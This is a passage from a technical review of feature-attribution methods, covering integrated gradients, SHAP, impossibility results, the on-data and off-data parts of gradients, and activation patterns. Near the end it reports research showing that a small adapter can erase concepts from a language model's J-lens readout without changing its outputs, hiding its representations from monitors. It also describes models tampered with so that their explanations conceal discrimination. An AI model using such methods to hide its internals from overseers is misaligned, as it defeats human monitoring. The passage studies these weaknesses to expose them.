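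The last two methods agree whenever the score is close to linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a general version of this for any method that is complete, gives nothing to features the model ignores, and treats a weighted sum of models as the weighted sum of their attributions. On smooth models, the output of such a method equals gradient times (input − baseline) plus a remainder. If the method also responds stably to changes in the model, and the features range from 0 to 1, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the score's largest curvature. With thousands of features this limit is loose, so the methods can still differ a great deal. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the rule about ignored features are too restrictive, and they propose a framework that keeps only the rule about weighted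 sums.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Integrated gradients always answers a question of the form "compared with what?", and different baselines give different answers for the same input. For the centroid of A, whose gradient is (2, 1) throughout:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid of B, (1, −2) | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Overall mean, (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
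| Zero, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, x1 gets a negative attribution, although raising x1 from its value at A would raise the score. The attribution is negative because x1 is lower at A than at the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents the absence of a signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. But several baselines can seem equally reasonable. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sturmfels and colleagues showed that black, white, blurred and random baselines can highlight entirely different regions of the same photograph. A loan application has no obvious blank version. In a clustered dataset, the centroid of another cluster is often the best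 choice, because people may want to know why one group scores higher than another.

The attribution also depends on the path. If x1 changes first and x2 second on the way from zero to A, x2 gets all the credit, because x1 has no effect while x2 is zero. The opposite order gives all the credit to x1, and both attributions are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a theorem showing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

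Averaging over every order of switching features is also fair in this sense, and it gives Shapley values, the basis of the popular method SHAP. Shapley values can differ from the results of integrated gradients. For the score min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the full difference of 1 to x1, while the Shapley method assigns one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, admit that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

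Attribution methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They say that attributions depend on five choices, including the reference point and the path, and ask researchers to report those choices.

### How the encoding changes the answer

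An attribution can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. It had the same weights as the first, and only the constants added in the first layer were changed, to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks gave the same output and the same gradients for every image.

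Gradient times input nevertheless gave different heatmaps for the two networks, because it multiplies the same slopes by different pixel values. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different heatmaps, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so each image was compared with a different reference. With a baseline made from the smallest pixel value in the data, the heatmaps stayed the same, because the baseline shifted along with the images.

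That baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift. The baseline uses the smallest pixel value everywhere, so it can't match a shift that varies across the image, and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps. They also constructed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, aiming to make gradient times input produce an attribution they had chosen beforehand.

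The running example shows a milder form of the same effect. If we record u = x1 − 1 instead of x1, the score becomes (u + 1)·x2 and A lies at (0, 2). The gradient is still (2, 1). But with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients changes from (1, 1) to (0, 2), and gradient times input changes from (2, 2) to (0, 2).

In each case the baseline stayed fixed while the data moved. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal* (2022) lists the guarantee that attributions stay the same if someone shifts or stretches the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match. Centroids automatically meet this condition for shifts, because adding a constant vector to all the data moves every centroid by that vector and leaves the k-means clusters unchanged. This is a good reason to use a centroid as a baseline rather than a row of zeros.

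### The impossibility theorem

Even with a sensible baseline, a complete attribution doesn't necessarily show how changing a feature would change the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the score's average over the baseline, which may be one point or a whole distribution. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

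The theorem concerns an analyst who wants to know how the score behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value, for example whether the score rises or falls. The analyst sees only the attributions and applies a rule to them, which may be randomized. Because the rule has to work for every model in a known class, it is judged by two worst-case rates of correct answers, one over the models whose score rises and one over the models whose score falls.

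There are two main assumptions.

- The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the interval of width 2δ around the input. One training example is enough if the baseline is the training data.
- The class of models must be rich enough to contain the local behaviours in question, continued elsewhere by simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, the two worst-case rates sum to at most 1. Calling every model "rising" gives a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "flat" and "changing".

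The proof uses the fact that a complete attribution depends on the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Changing the model far from the input can therefore change the attribution arbitrarily without changing the model's behaviour near the input. Three single-feature models illustrate this, with the input at x = 1, the baseline at x = 0 and δ = 0.1.

| Model | Shape | Slope at x = 1 | Attribution |
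|---|---|---|---|
| P | f = x | 1 | 1 |
| Q | Climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls | −1 | 1 |
| R | Falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, then equals x | 1 | −4 |

P and Q have the same attribution but opposite slopes. The attributions of P and R are very different, even though the two models behave identically near the input. With one feature, completeness alone determines these attributions. With many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

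The worst case is a demanding standard, and nobody trains a network to look like R. But the failure doesn't require strange models. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at 1, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. (This holds for baselines where xⁿ averages between ½ and 1.)

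The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't support conclusions about what happens when a feature changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it too loosely, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both properties. Integrated gradients still serves its original purpose, since x2 accounts for the whole difference between A and B along the straight line between them.

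### What the plain gradient can detect

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result instead. Suppose that when the feature moves by up to δ, some models' scores change by at most δε/2 and others' change by more than δε. For any rate ε, the gradient perfectly separates the two groups if δ is small enough. Complete and linear methods fail at this task, however small the changes are, because they still depend on a distant baseline.

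The faster the slope can change, the smaller δ must be. For any fixed δ, some smooth scores have a slope of zero at the input and still rise steeply within δ of it. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, any δ up to ε/(2β) is small enough. In the saturating example, β is 25 between 0 and 1, so with ε = 1 the guarantee covers steps of up to 0.02.

### Experiments on real data

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the theory's worst case. They used five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess endings, proteins and abalone ages) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network.

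They obtained the correct answers by querying the model. For each example and feature, they made 20 copies in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The first task was to say whether raising the feature would increase the average score more than lowering it. The second was to say whether the score varied more than it did for 80% of other cases. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten per image.

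| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all cases | Close to guessing |
| Integrated gradients | Close to guessing in almost all cases, and dependent on the baseline | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME | Sometimes much better than guessing | Close to guessing |

LIME fits a small linear model to the scores of randomly altered copies of the input. For integrated gradients, a baseline of each feature's minimum generally did better than zeros, which here meant the average of the data. The overall mean may therefore be a poor baseline.

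Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the gradient did well on tabular data because the networks there had learned fairly simple functions. The image results are harder to interpret because moving a single pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects a good classifier, so there may have been little to detect. The researchers also had to approximate SHAP for images by masking groups of pixels, which reveals little about any one pixel. Both tasks concern small changes to single features, which suits local methods. But people use a gradient at a centroid to answer this kind of question, and for that purpose the tabular results favour the gradient over the more elaborate methods that followed it.

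### Asking the model directly

The practical advice of Bilodeau and colleagues is to state the question precisely and then answer it by evaluating the model many times. They give a guarantee for the question of whether a feature matters at all. Suppose that the score changes by at most L per unit of the feature. Draw n random values of the feature within the range δ, and report an effect if the score moves by more than ε for any of them. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

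1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the score, five evaluations are enough to detect an effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly, in every combination, takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach a detection rate above 90%, because the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

For explanations at centroids, it is usually practical to change one feature at a time and recompute the score. With ten clusters, 20 features and ten values per feature, this takes 2,000 evaluations, which most models can process in one batch. The gradient can then help narrow down which joint changes to test.

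### Later results

Since the theorem, researchers have mostly asked what else an explanation needs to be reliable. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs further than the prediction at the explained input alone does. By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if we know only that the score is differentiable, even with a limit on how steep it can be. Bending the score in a tiny neighbourhood of the input can always produce any permitted gradient without changing the score at a finite sample of other points. Even if the score is nearly a straight line, a tiny ripple like the one Srinivas and Fleuret describe is enough to change the gradient in this way.

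The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. This agrees with the positive result of Bilodeau and colleagues and makes its condition explicit. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error of the linear approximation for a step d is at most

½β‖d‖².

In the saturating example, with β = 25, the error limit for a step of 0.2 from zero is 0.5, and the actual error is 0.37. An analyst who knows β can therefore give a guaranteed range for each predicted effect. For most trained networks nobody knows a useful value of β, although developers can build one into a network.

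Explaining more points doesn't remove the need for such a limit. Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient is uninformative for a class of models, any finite number of gradients is too, because a model can be bent in the same way at each point separately. So using 50 centroids instead of five can't by itself guarantee anything about the space between them. The proof covers only conclusions that are certain, and they leave open what many gradients can show with high probability. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

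Limiting a model's steepness isn't enough to prevent misleading SHAP scores. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under such a limit, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model that satisfies a limit of this kind but still has misleading SHAP scores. However, Günther and colleagues find SHAP informative for decision trees of limited depth.

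Retraining causes a separate problem, because equally accurate models can rely on different features when those features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to the individual model, stable from one trained model to the next, and complete all at once. "Complete" here, unlike above, means that the ranking puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair. Averaging attributions over many models restores stability but leaves correlated features tied. Gradients are affected too, so an analyst who reports that income matters more than savings may find the order reversed after the next training run.

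SHAP values can show that a model doesn't use a feature if the data is shuffled before they are computed. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over the dataset and discard the feature if the result is near zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a score on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature, although that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different data points and so evaluates the score off the ring, where its values can cancel the feature's effect. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. If the feature's SHAP value is then zero everywhere, the model doesn't use the feature on that enlarged set of inputs. However, shuffling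 produces rows whose feature values never occur together, so the conclusion depends on how the model behaves on inputs that don't exist.

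## When the gradient points where the data never go

A gradient can also depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. It contains a slope for every direction in the input space, but real inputs often vary in only a few directions. Suppose a loan application gives the applicant's income twice, as x1 from the employer and x2 from the tax office, and the two figures always agree. Then the scores x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 are equal on every data point.

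| Score | Gradient | Part along the data | Remainder | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (1.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1.05 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10·x1 − 9·x2 | (10, −9) | (0.5, 0.5) | (9.5, −9.5) | 1 | 1.95 |

No test on real data can distinguish these models, but their gradients imply conflicting changes to the inputs. To follow the gradient (10, −9), an applicant would have to raise x1 and lower x2, which is impossible if the two are always equal.

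The data vary only along u = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of a gradient g onto this direction is (g·u)u, which equals (0.5, 0.5) for all three scores. This on-data part supports one prediction, that raising both features by 1 raises the score by 1. It doesn't show that a model uses both features equally, since the score x1 ignores x2. The rest of the gradient, the off-data part, is perpendicular to u. A gradient can have an off-data part even at a realistic centroid such as (1, 1), so replacing an impossible centroid with a real example doesn't solve the problem.

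### What training leaves open

Training compares the model's outputs with the correct answers on real data, so it determines only the on-data part of the gradient. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure, the off-data part of the weights keeps its random starting value unless the developers penalise large weights.

Researchers commonly assume that realistic images lie near a curved surface rather than a straight line or flat plane. This surface, the data manifold, has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. The tangent space at an image consists of the directions in which the image can move slightly without leaving the surface. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that a model's slopes perpendicular to the surface can change almost arbitrarily while its outputs on the surface stay the same.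 Perpendicular directions usually far outnumber tangent ones, so a tampered model can produce almost any explanation. Unlike adding the same function to every logit, this tampering changes the predictions off the surface.

In one of their examples, a bank computes the log-odds of granting a loan as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the log-odds changes no decision, but it changes the gradient for gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look unimportant. The on-data part of the gradient is about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, so it still exposes the discrimination.

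Anders and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to give nearly the same outputs as the originals but explanations shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. After they projected the explanations onto estimated tangent spaces, the copies' explanations were again similar to the originals'. Training a copy to manipulate the projected explanations directly was much less effective.

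### Splitting a cluster's gradient

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to estimate which directions the data take. It finds the perpendicular directions in which a cluster varies most.

1. Put the features on comparable scales and subtract the centroid from every member of the cluster.
2. Compute the cluster's covariance matrix S and its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, ordered by how much the members vary along each.
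3. Keep the first k eigenvectors, for example enough to account for 95% of the variance.
4. Compute the on-data part, g_on = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_k)u_k.
5. Subtract it from the gradient to get the off-data part, g_off = g − g_on.
6. Report both parts and the fraction ‖g_on‖/‖g‖.

With d features, a random vector has a fraction of about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for 10 directions out of 1,000. A gradient with a fraction near this value is about as aligned with the data's main directions as a random vector is.

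Like the steepest direction, the entries of g_on depend on the units. If the tax office records income in units a hundred times smaller, then x2 = 100·x1, and g_on for the score x1 changes from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.0001, 0.01). The effect of a joint change, such as how much the score rises when both income figures rise by $1,000, doesn't depend on the units, so it's safer to describe such effects than to rank the entries of g_on.

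√(gᵀSg) doesn't depend on the units or on a choice of k. It is the standard deviation, within the cluster, of the linear approximation to the score given by the gradient. It has the same value for all three scores in the first example, because directions in which the data don't vary contribute nothing to it.

### Curved data and small clusters

Principal components give a flat approximation to the cluster, which can be poor if the data are curved. Suppose a cluster's members are spread evenly along half of a circle. At every point, the data vary along only one direction. But the first principal component accounts for just 84% of the variance, so an analyst who wants 95% will keep both components and rule out no direction. Keeping only the first is no better, because at the two ends of the half circle the data vary at right angles to it. Splitting the half circle into six equal clusters raises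 the first component's share to 99.5% in each.

However, smaller clusters contain fewer points, and n points can reveal at most n − 1 directions. A cluster of 50 images with 1,000 pixels each reveals at most 49. If realistic images vary in 200 directions, the analyst will wrongly count at least 151 of them as off-data. Anders and colleagues estimated tangent spaces from each image's nearest neighbours for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were too far apart for this method, so the team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They took the tangent directions from the derivatives of its reconstruction step. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

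For hidden layers, we can also estimate the tangent space from the network's derivatives. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, trained a small network on a task whose internal geometry they could work out. Principal components of neighbouring activations gave a noisy estimate of the tangent space. They got a nearly perfect estimate by multiplying the directions in which the inputs vary by the network's derivatives, which shows how each input direction moves the activations.

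Choosing the cutoff in step 3 takes judgement even for flat data. If the difference between x1 and x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, the score 10·x1 − 9·x2, which equals x1 + 9(x1 − x2), typically differs from x1 by 0.09. The training data then contain a little information about the off-data part. Principal components rank directions only by variance, so the cutoff can also remove a feature that hardly varies within a cluster but matters a great deal to the model. Methods that average over missing features face a similar difficulty. Sarpong and Commey explain that SHAP can stay on the data manifold by filling in missing features according to their distribution given the known ones, but estimating these distributions is hard when there are many features.

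### Uses of the off-data part

The off-data part of the gradient shows how to fool the model. In the first example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.05, 0.95) nearly doubles the score 10·x1 − 9·x2, although each feature changes by only 5%. Attackers exploit the same weakness in image classifiers by changing a picture imperceptibly so that the classifier mislabels it. An analyst looking for such inputs should follow the off-data part rather than discard it.

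The off-data part of the gradient also shows what could happen if the data change. Suppose the tax rate in the bank example falls from 40% to 30%. For an applicant whose income is one unit on the bank's scale, the tampered model's log-odds rise by 1,000 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 100, enough to approve almost anyone, while the original model's log-odds don't change. A very large off-data part is therefore a warning even if the model performs perfectly on existing data.

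### A block that carries no information

Input gradients are hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows exactly which pixels a classifier uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST dataset to avoid this problem. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

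Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image highlights places where other images have informative features. To test this explanation, they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit.

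They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset, in which each input has several blocks and the signal appears in one block from the first half. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes can have equally large gradients in every block of the first half. The gradient is zero in the other half, so it correctly excludes blocks that never contain the signal, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

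These gradients may still describe the model accurately. Drawing faint strokes of a digit over the pattern might change the score, even though no image in the data has a digit in both blocks. But this doesn't show that the model used the pattern to classify the image. Clustering could help if one cluster contained only images with the digit on top and the pattern were identical in all of them, because the on-data part of the gradient would then be zero in the pattern block.

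For real photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked each image's pixels by gradient size. They then compared the accuracy of two new networks, one trained on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and the other on images that kept only the lowest-ranked. With ordinary ResNets, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet when the images kept fewer than 40% of their pixels, so the gradient's ranking was worse than random. The ranking was useful for a simpler network that reads house numbers. The test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original.

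### Do clear explanations follow the data?

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed that an image explanation is meaningful only if it lies close to the tangent space. To measure this, they needed images with a known tangent space, so they trained a network to generate handwritten digits from 10 numbers. The resulting images had 1,024 pixels but could vary in only 10 directions at any point.

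| Explanation | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 |
| Gradient of an ordinary classifier | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary classifier | 0.40 |
| Gradient of a robustly trained classifier | 0.68 |

The ordinary classifier's gradient had a larger on-data part than a random vector would, but it was still mostly off-data, even though the classifier was right on more than 99% of test images. A fraction of 0.31 means that the on-data part makes up about 10% of the gradient's squared length. During training, the fraction started at the random level, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can make no errors while nearly half of its gradients are entirely perpendicular to the data.

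Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare explanations without telling them what the pictures were. In one task, people chose the picture that better highlighted the object in a photograph. They preferred gradient times input (average fraction 0.43) to the plain gradient (0.27) by 217 choices to 36. In another, people compared the part of a digit's explanation in the tangent space with the perpendicular part. The tangent part looked more structured in all 580 cases where they expressed a preference. This is weak evidence that the tangent part explains the model, because the digit generator supplied the tangent directions and any combination of them is likely to look structured. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random vector in the tangent space, unrelated to the classifier, looks structured. They regard closeness to the data as necessary for a good explanation, but not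 sufficient.

### Why robust training gives cleaner gradients

Robust training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. One method, adversarial training, trains the model on images altered slightly to cause errors. Another adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss as a penalty. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In the pixel-ranking test, a positive score means that the highest-ranked pixels were more useful. With 20% of pixels kept, three other types of network scored −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

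Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that splits the penalty in two. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its on-data and off-data parts. Fitting the labels requires on-data slopes, but a model can usually reduce its off-data slopes without making more errors on the data. A moderate penalty therefore removes mostly off-data slopes. In the first example, every gradient (a, b) that fits the data satisfies a + b = 1, and the shortest is (0.5, 0.5), which has no off-data part.

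Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Networks with little robust training were more sensitive to random changes off the data manifold than along it. Increasing the penalty at first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. Beyond some point, the on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like those from an image-generating model at an intermediate level of robustness, so more robustness isn't always better for explanations. Srinivas and colleagues don't have a rigorous proof that robust training behaves this way in neural networks.

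Gradients that follow the data can still highlight irrelevant features, because backgrounds vary too. Srinivas and colleagues separate the signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, from the distractor. They argue that an ideal classifier's gradients contain only the signal. This fails for suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but which a good model may still need. When they added a letter "A" to pictures of digits as a distractor, an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

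Making a network's gradients cleaner can reduce its accuracy. In the earlier experiments by Srinivas and Fleuret, the network whose implicit density better matched the data classified 72.2% of test images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. Also, an explanation of a robust model may not apply to the deployed model it stands in for.

### Shattered and manipulated gradients

Depth can also make gradients noisy. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that in untrained, plain networks of rectified linear units, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. With 24 layers, it is about one in 17 million, so the gradient resembles random noise as the input changes. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√L with the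 usual rescaling of activations. Both results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the problem. The results don't show that a trained network's gradient at a centroid is noise, but they are a reason to check whether it changes sharply at nearby points.

An attacker can exploit such sharp changes by altering the input instead of the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, using 100 photographs for each. They changed each photograph almost invisibly until its explanation resembled that of a different photograph. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

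Dombrowski and colleagues traced this to curvature. The gradient of a network of rectified linear units jumps where two of its linear pieces meet. Replacing each unit with a smooth function means the gradient's direction can change only gradually between inputs with the same score. They proved a limit on this change that tightens as the function gets smoother. Computing the explanations on a smoothed copy of the network undid the manipulation in a single pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. However, smoothing doesn't determine the slopes off the data, so it isn't a general defence against a tampered model.

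### Newer evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds noisy gradients in widely used networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) says that standard training objectives don't regularise input gradients. It also presents shattering as a general effect of depth, which goes further than the theory of Balduzzi and colleagues.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) tested three pretrained image classifiers, including one that uses attention, the main mechanism of language models. Moving an image along the gradient of a class for ten steps produced mostly noisy changes that looked like an adversarial attack. They therefore changed how the gradient is calculated in the backward pass. A rectified linear unit normally blocks the gradient when its input is negative, but their method lets part of it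 through, which roughly imitates averaging over nearby inputs. Following the altered gradient for "ostrich" added recognisable necks and beaks to pictures without ostriches. The altered gradients also gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and location. However, they are no longer the slope of the score, so an analyst who wants to know the effect of a change still has to make the change and run the model.

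For language models, the off-data part of the gradient is both untrustworthy and useful. Mackey and colleagues studied the J-lens, a recent tool that translates a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely, on three open models from 2024 (Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B). The J-lens uses the slopes of the last layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's, averaged over many texts. They proved that, under mild conditions, someone could change this readout arbitrarily without changing the model's behaviour on its data. They then trained a small adapter that erased concepts from the readout while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. A developer could use such a change to hide what a model is representing from anyone who monitors it with the J-lens.

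Projecting the slopes onto the tangent spaces made the J-lens substantially worse, although it should have solved this problem. In the middle and later layers, the on-data slopes largely cancelled out, and much of the useful information was in the off-data part. Mackey and colleagues suggest that this part isn't arbitrary in an untampered model, because regularisation and the network's limited capacity also shape it. But it's difficult to guarantee what information it preserves. An analyst who splits a gradient in a hidden layer should therefore keep the off-data part and test it separately.

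## When the model uses features that say nothing about the outcome

A gradient can describe the model correctly and still highlight a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose two electrodes record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest, s, mixed with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

If s and d are independent, x2 contains no information about s. But subtracting x2 from x1 leaves exactly s, so the best score is f = x1 − x2, and its gradient is (1, −1) at every centroid. An analyst looking for the source of the signal would conclude that both electrodes pick it up equally strongly, although the second doesn't pick it up at all. Here x2 is a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier example, where the model uses age only to correct blood pressure.

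The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). They warn that a surgeon who used a model's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative feature's. In their second example, the class has a correlation of 0.83 with x1 and 0.04 with the suppressor, x2. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the class and gives x2 twice the weight of x1.

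A better model would still have this problem, because the best possible score needs x2. Removing the off-data part of the gradient wouldn't help either, because real inputs vary in both s and d, so the gradient has no off-data part.

### Activation patterns

The gradient shows how the score responds to the features. To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction and measure how the features vary with the score. Measure every feature, and the score, from its mean. Then write the features as a multiple of the score plus a remainder e that is uncorrelated with the score:

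x = a f + e.

Multiplying both sides by f and averaging over the data eliminates e and leaves Cov(x, f) = a Var(f). For a linear score f = w·x, the covariance of the features with the score is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The variance of the score is wᵀΣw. Therefore

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The vector a is the activation pattern. Each entry is roughly how much the corresponding feature differs, on average, between inputs whose scores differ by one.

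In the example, let s have variance 1 and d have variance v. The rows of Σ are (1 + v, v) and (v, v), and w is (1, −1), so

Σw = (1 + v − v, v − v) = (1, 0).

The score's variance is 1, so the activation pattern is also (1, 0), however strong the disturbance is. It correctly shows that the signal appears only at the first electrode.

Haufe and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 64 channels, a strong disturbance and a known layout of the signal. The weights of three linear classifiers correlated with the true layout at 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns computed from those weights correlated with it at 0.96 or higher. In real recordings of resting brain waves, a single electrical source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each of five patterns, but not for the corresponding weights. This supports the patterns, because brain sources should produce simple, smooth distributions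 of voltage across the scalp.

The pattern depends on how well the model extracts the signal. If v is 1 and a poorer model subtracts only half of x2, its score is s + 0.5d, and the second electrode reappears in its pattern, which is (1.2, 0.4). Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

A pattern can also highlight features that the model ignores. If a third electrode duplicates the first and the model gives it no weight, its slope is 0 but its entry in the pattern is 1. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the features have the same covariance with the score as with the true outcome, so an analyst could obtain the pattern, up to scale, without looking at the model.

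### Patterns within a cluster

Near a centroid, a nonlinear score is approximately linear, with the gradient g as its weights. If S is the covariance matrix of the features within the cluster, the cluster's activation pattern is

a = Sg / (gᵀSg).

The denominator is the variance of the linearised score within the cluster. Each entry of the pattern is in the feature's units, so an analyst can report, for example, that within a cluster, applicants whose log-odds of repayment are one higher earn $8,000 more on average. This describes the cluster's members and doesn't imply that an extra $8,000 would raise anyone's log-odds by one.

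However, clustering can make the suppressor reappear in the pattern. Suppose s and d are normally distributed with variance 1, and a cluster is a round neighbourhood in which each data point's weight falls off with distance from the centre like a normal curve. The pattern for the score x1 − x2 then depends on the neighbourhood's width.

| Width (standard deviation of the curve) | Pattern for x1 | Pattern for x2 |
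|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (all the data) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | −0.48 |

In a very small neighbourhood, the pattern points in the same direction as the gradient. Among inputs with nearly the same x1, a larger disturbance means a smaller signal, because the two must add up to nearly the same total. So x2 contains information about s within the cluster, although it contains none in the data as a whole. Statisticians call x1 a collider because two separate causes affect it, and they call the association that appears when x1 is held nearly fixed collider bias.

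Choosing the number of clusters therefore involves a trade-off, because smaller clusters make the centroid gradient more representative of the members but make the cluster pattern worse at removing suppressors. One solution is to combine the centroid gradient with the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, which gives (1, 0) here. This works if the disturbance affects the features in the same way throughout the dataset. An analyst who isn't sure whether it does can report both versions.

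### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to explanations of individual inputs with a method called PatternLocal.

1. Describe inputs by a manageable number of features, for example by dividing images into regions.
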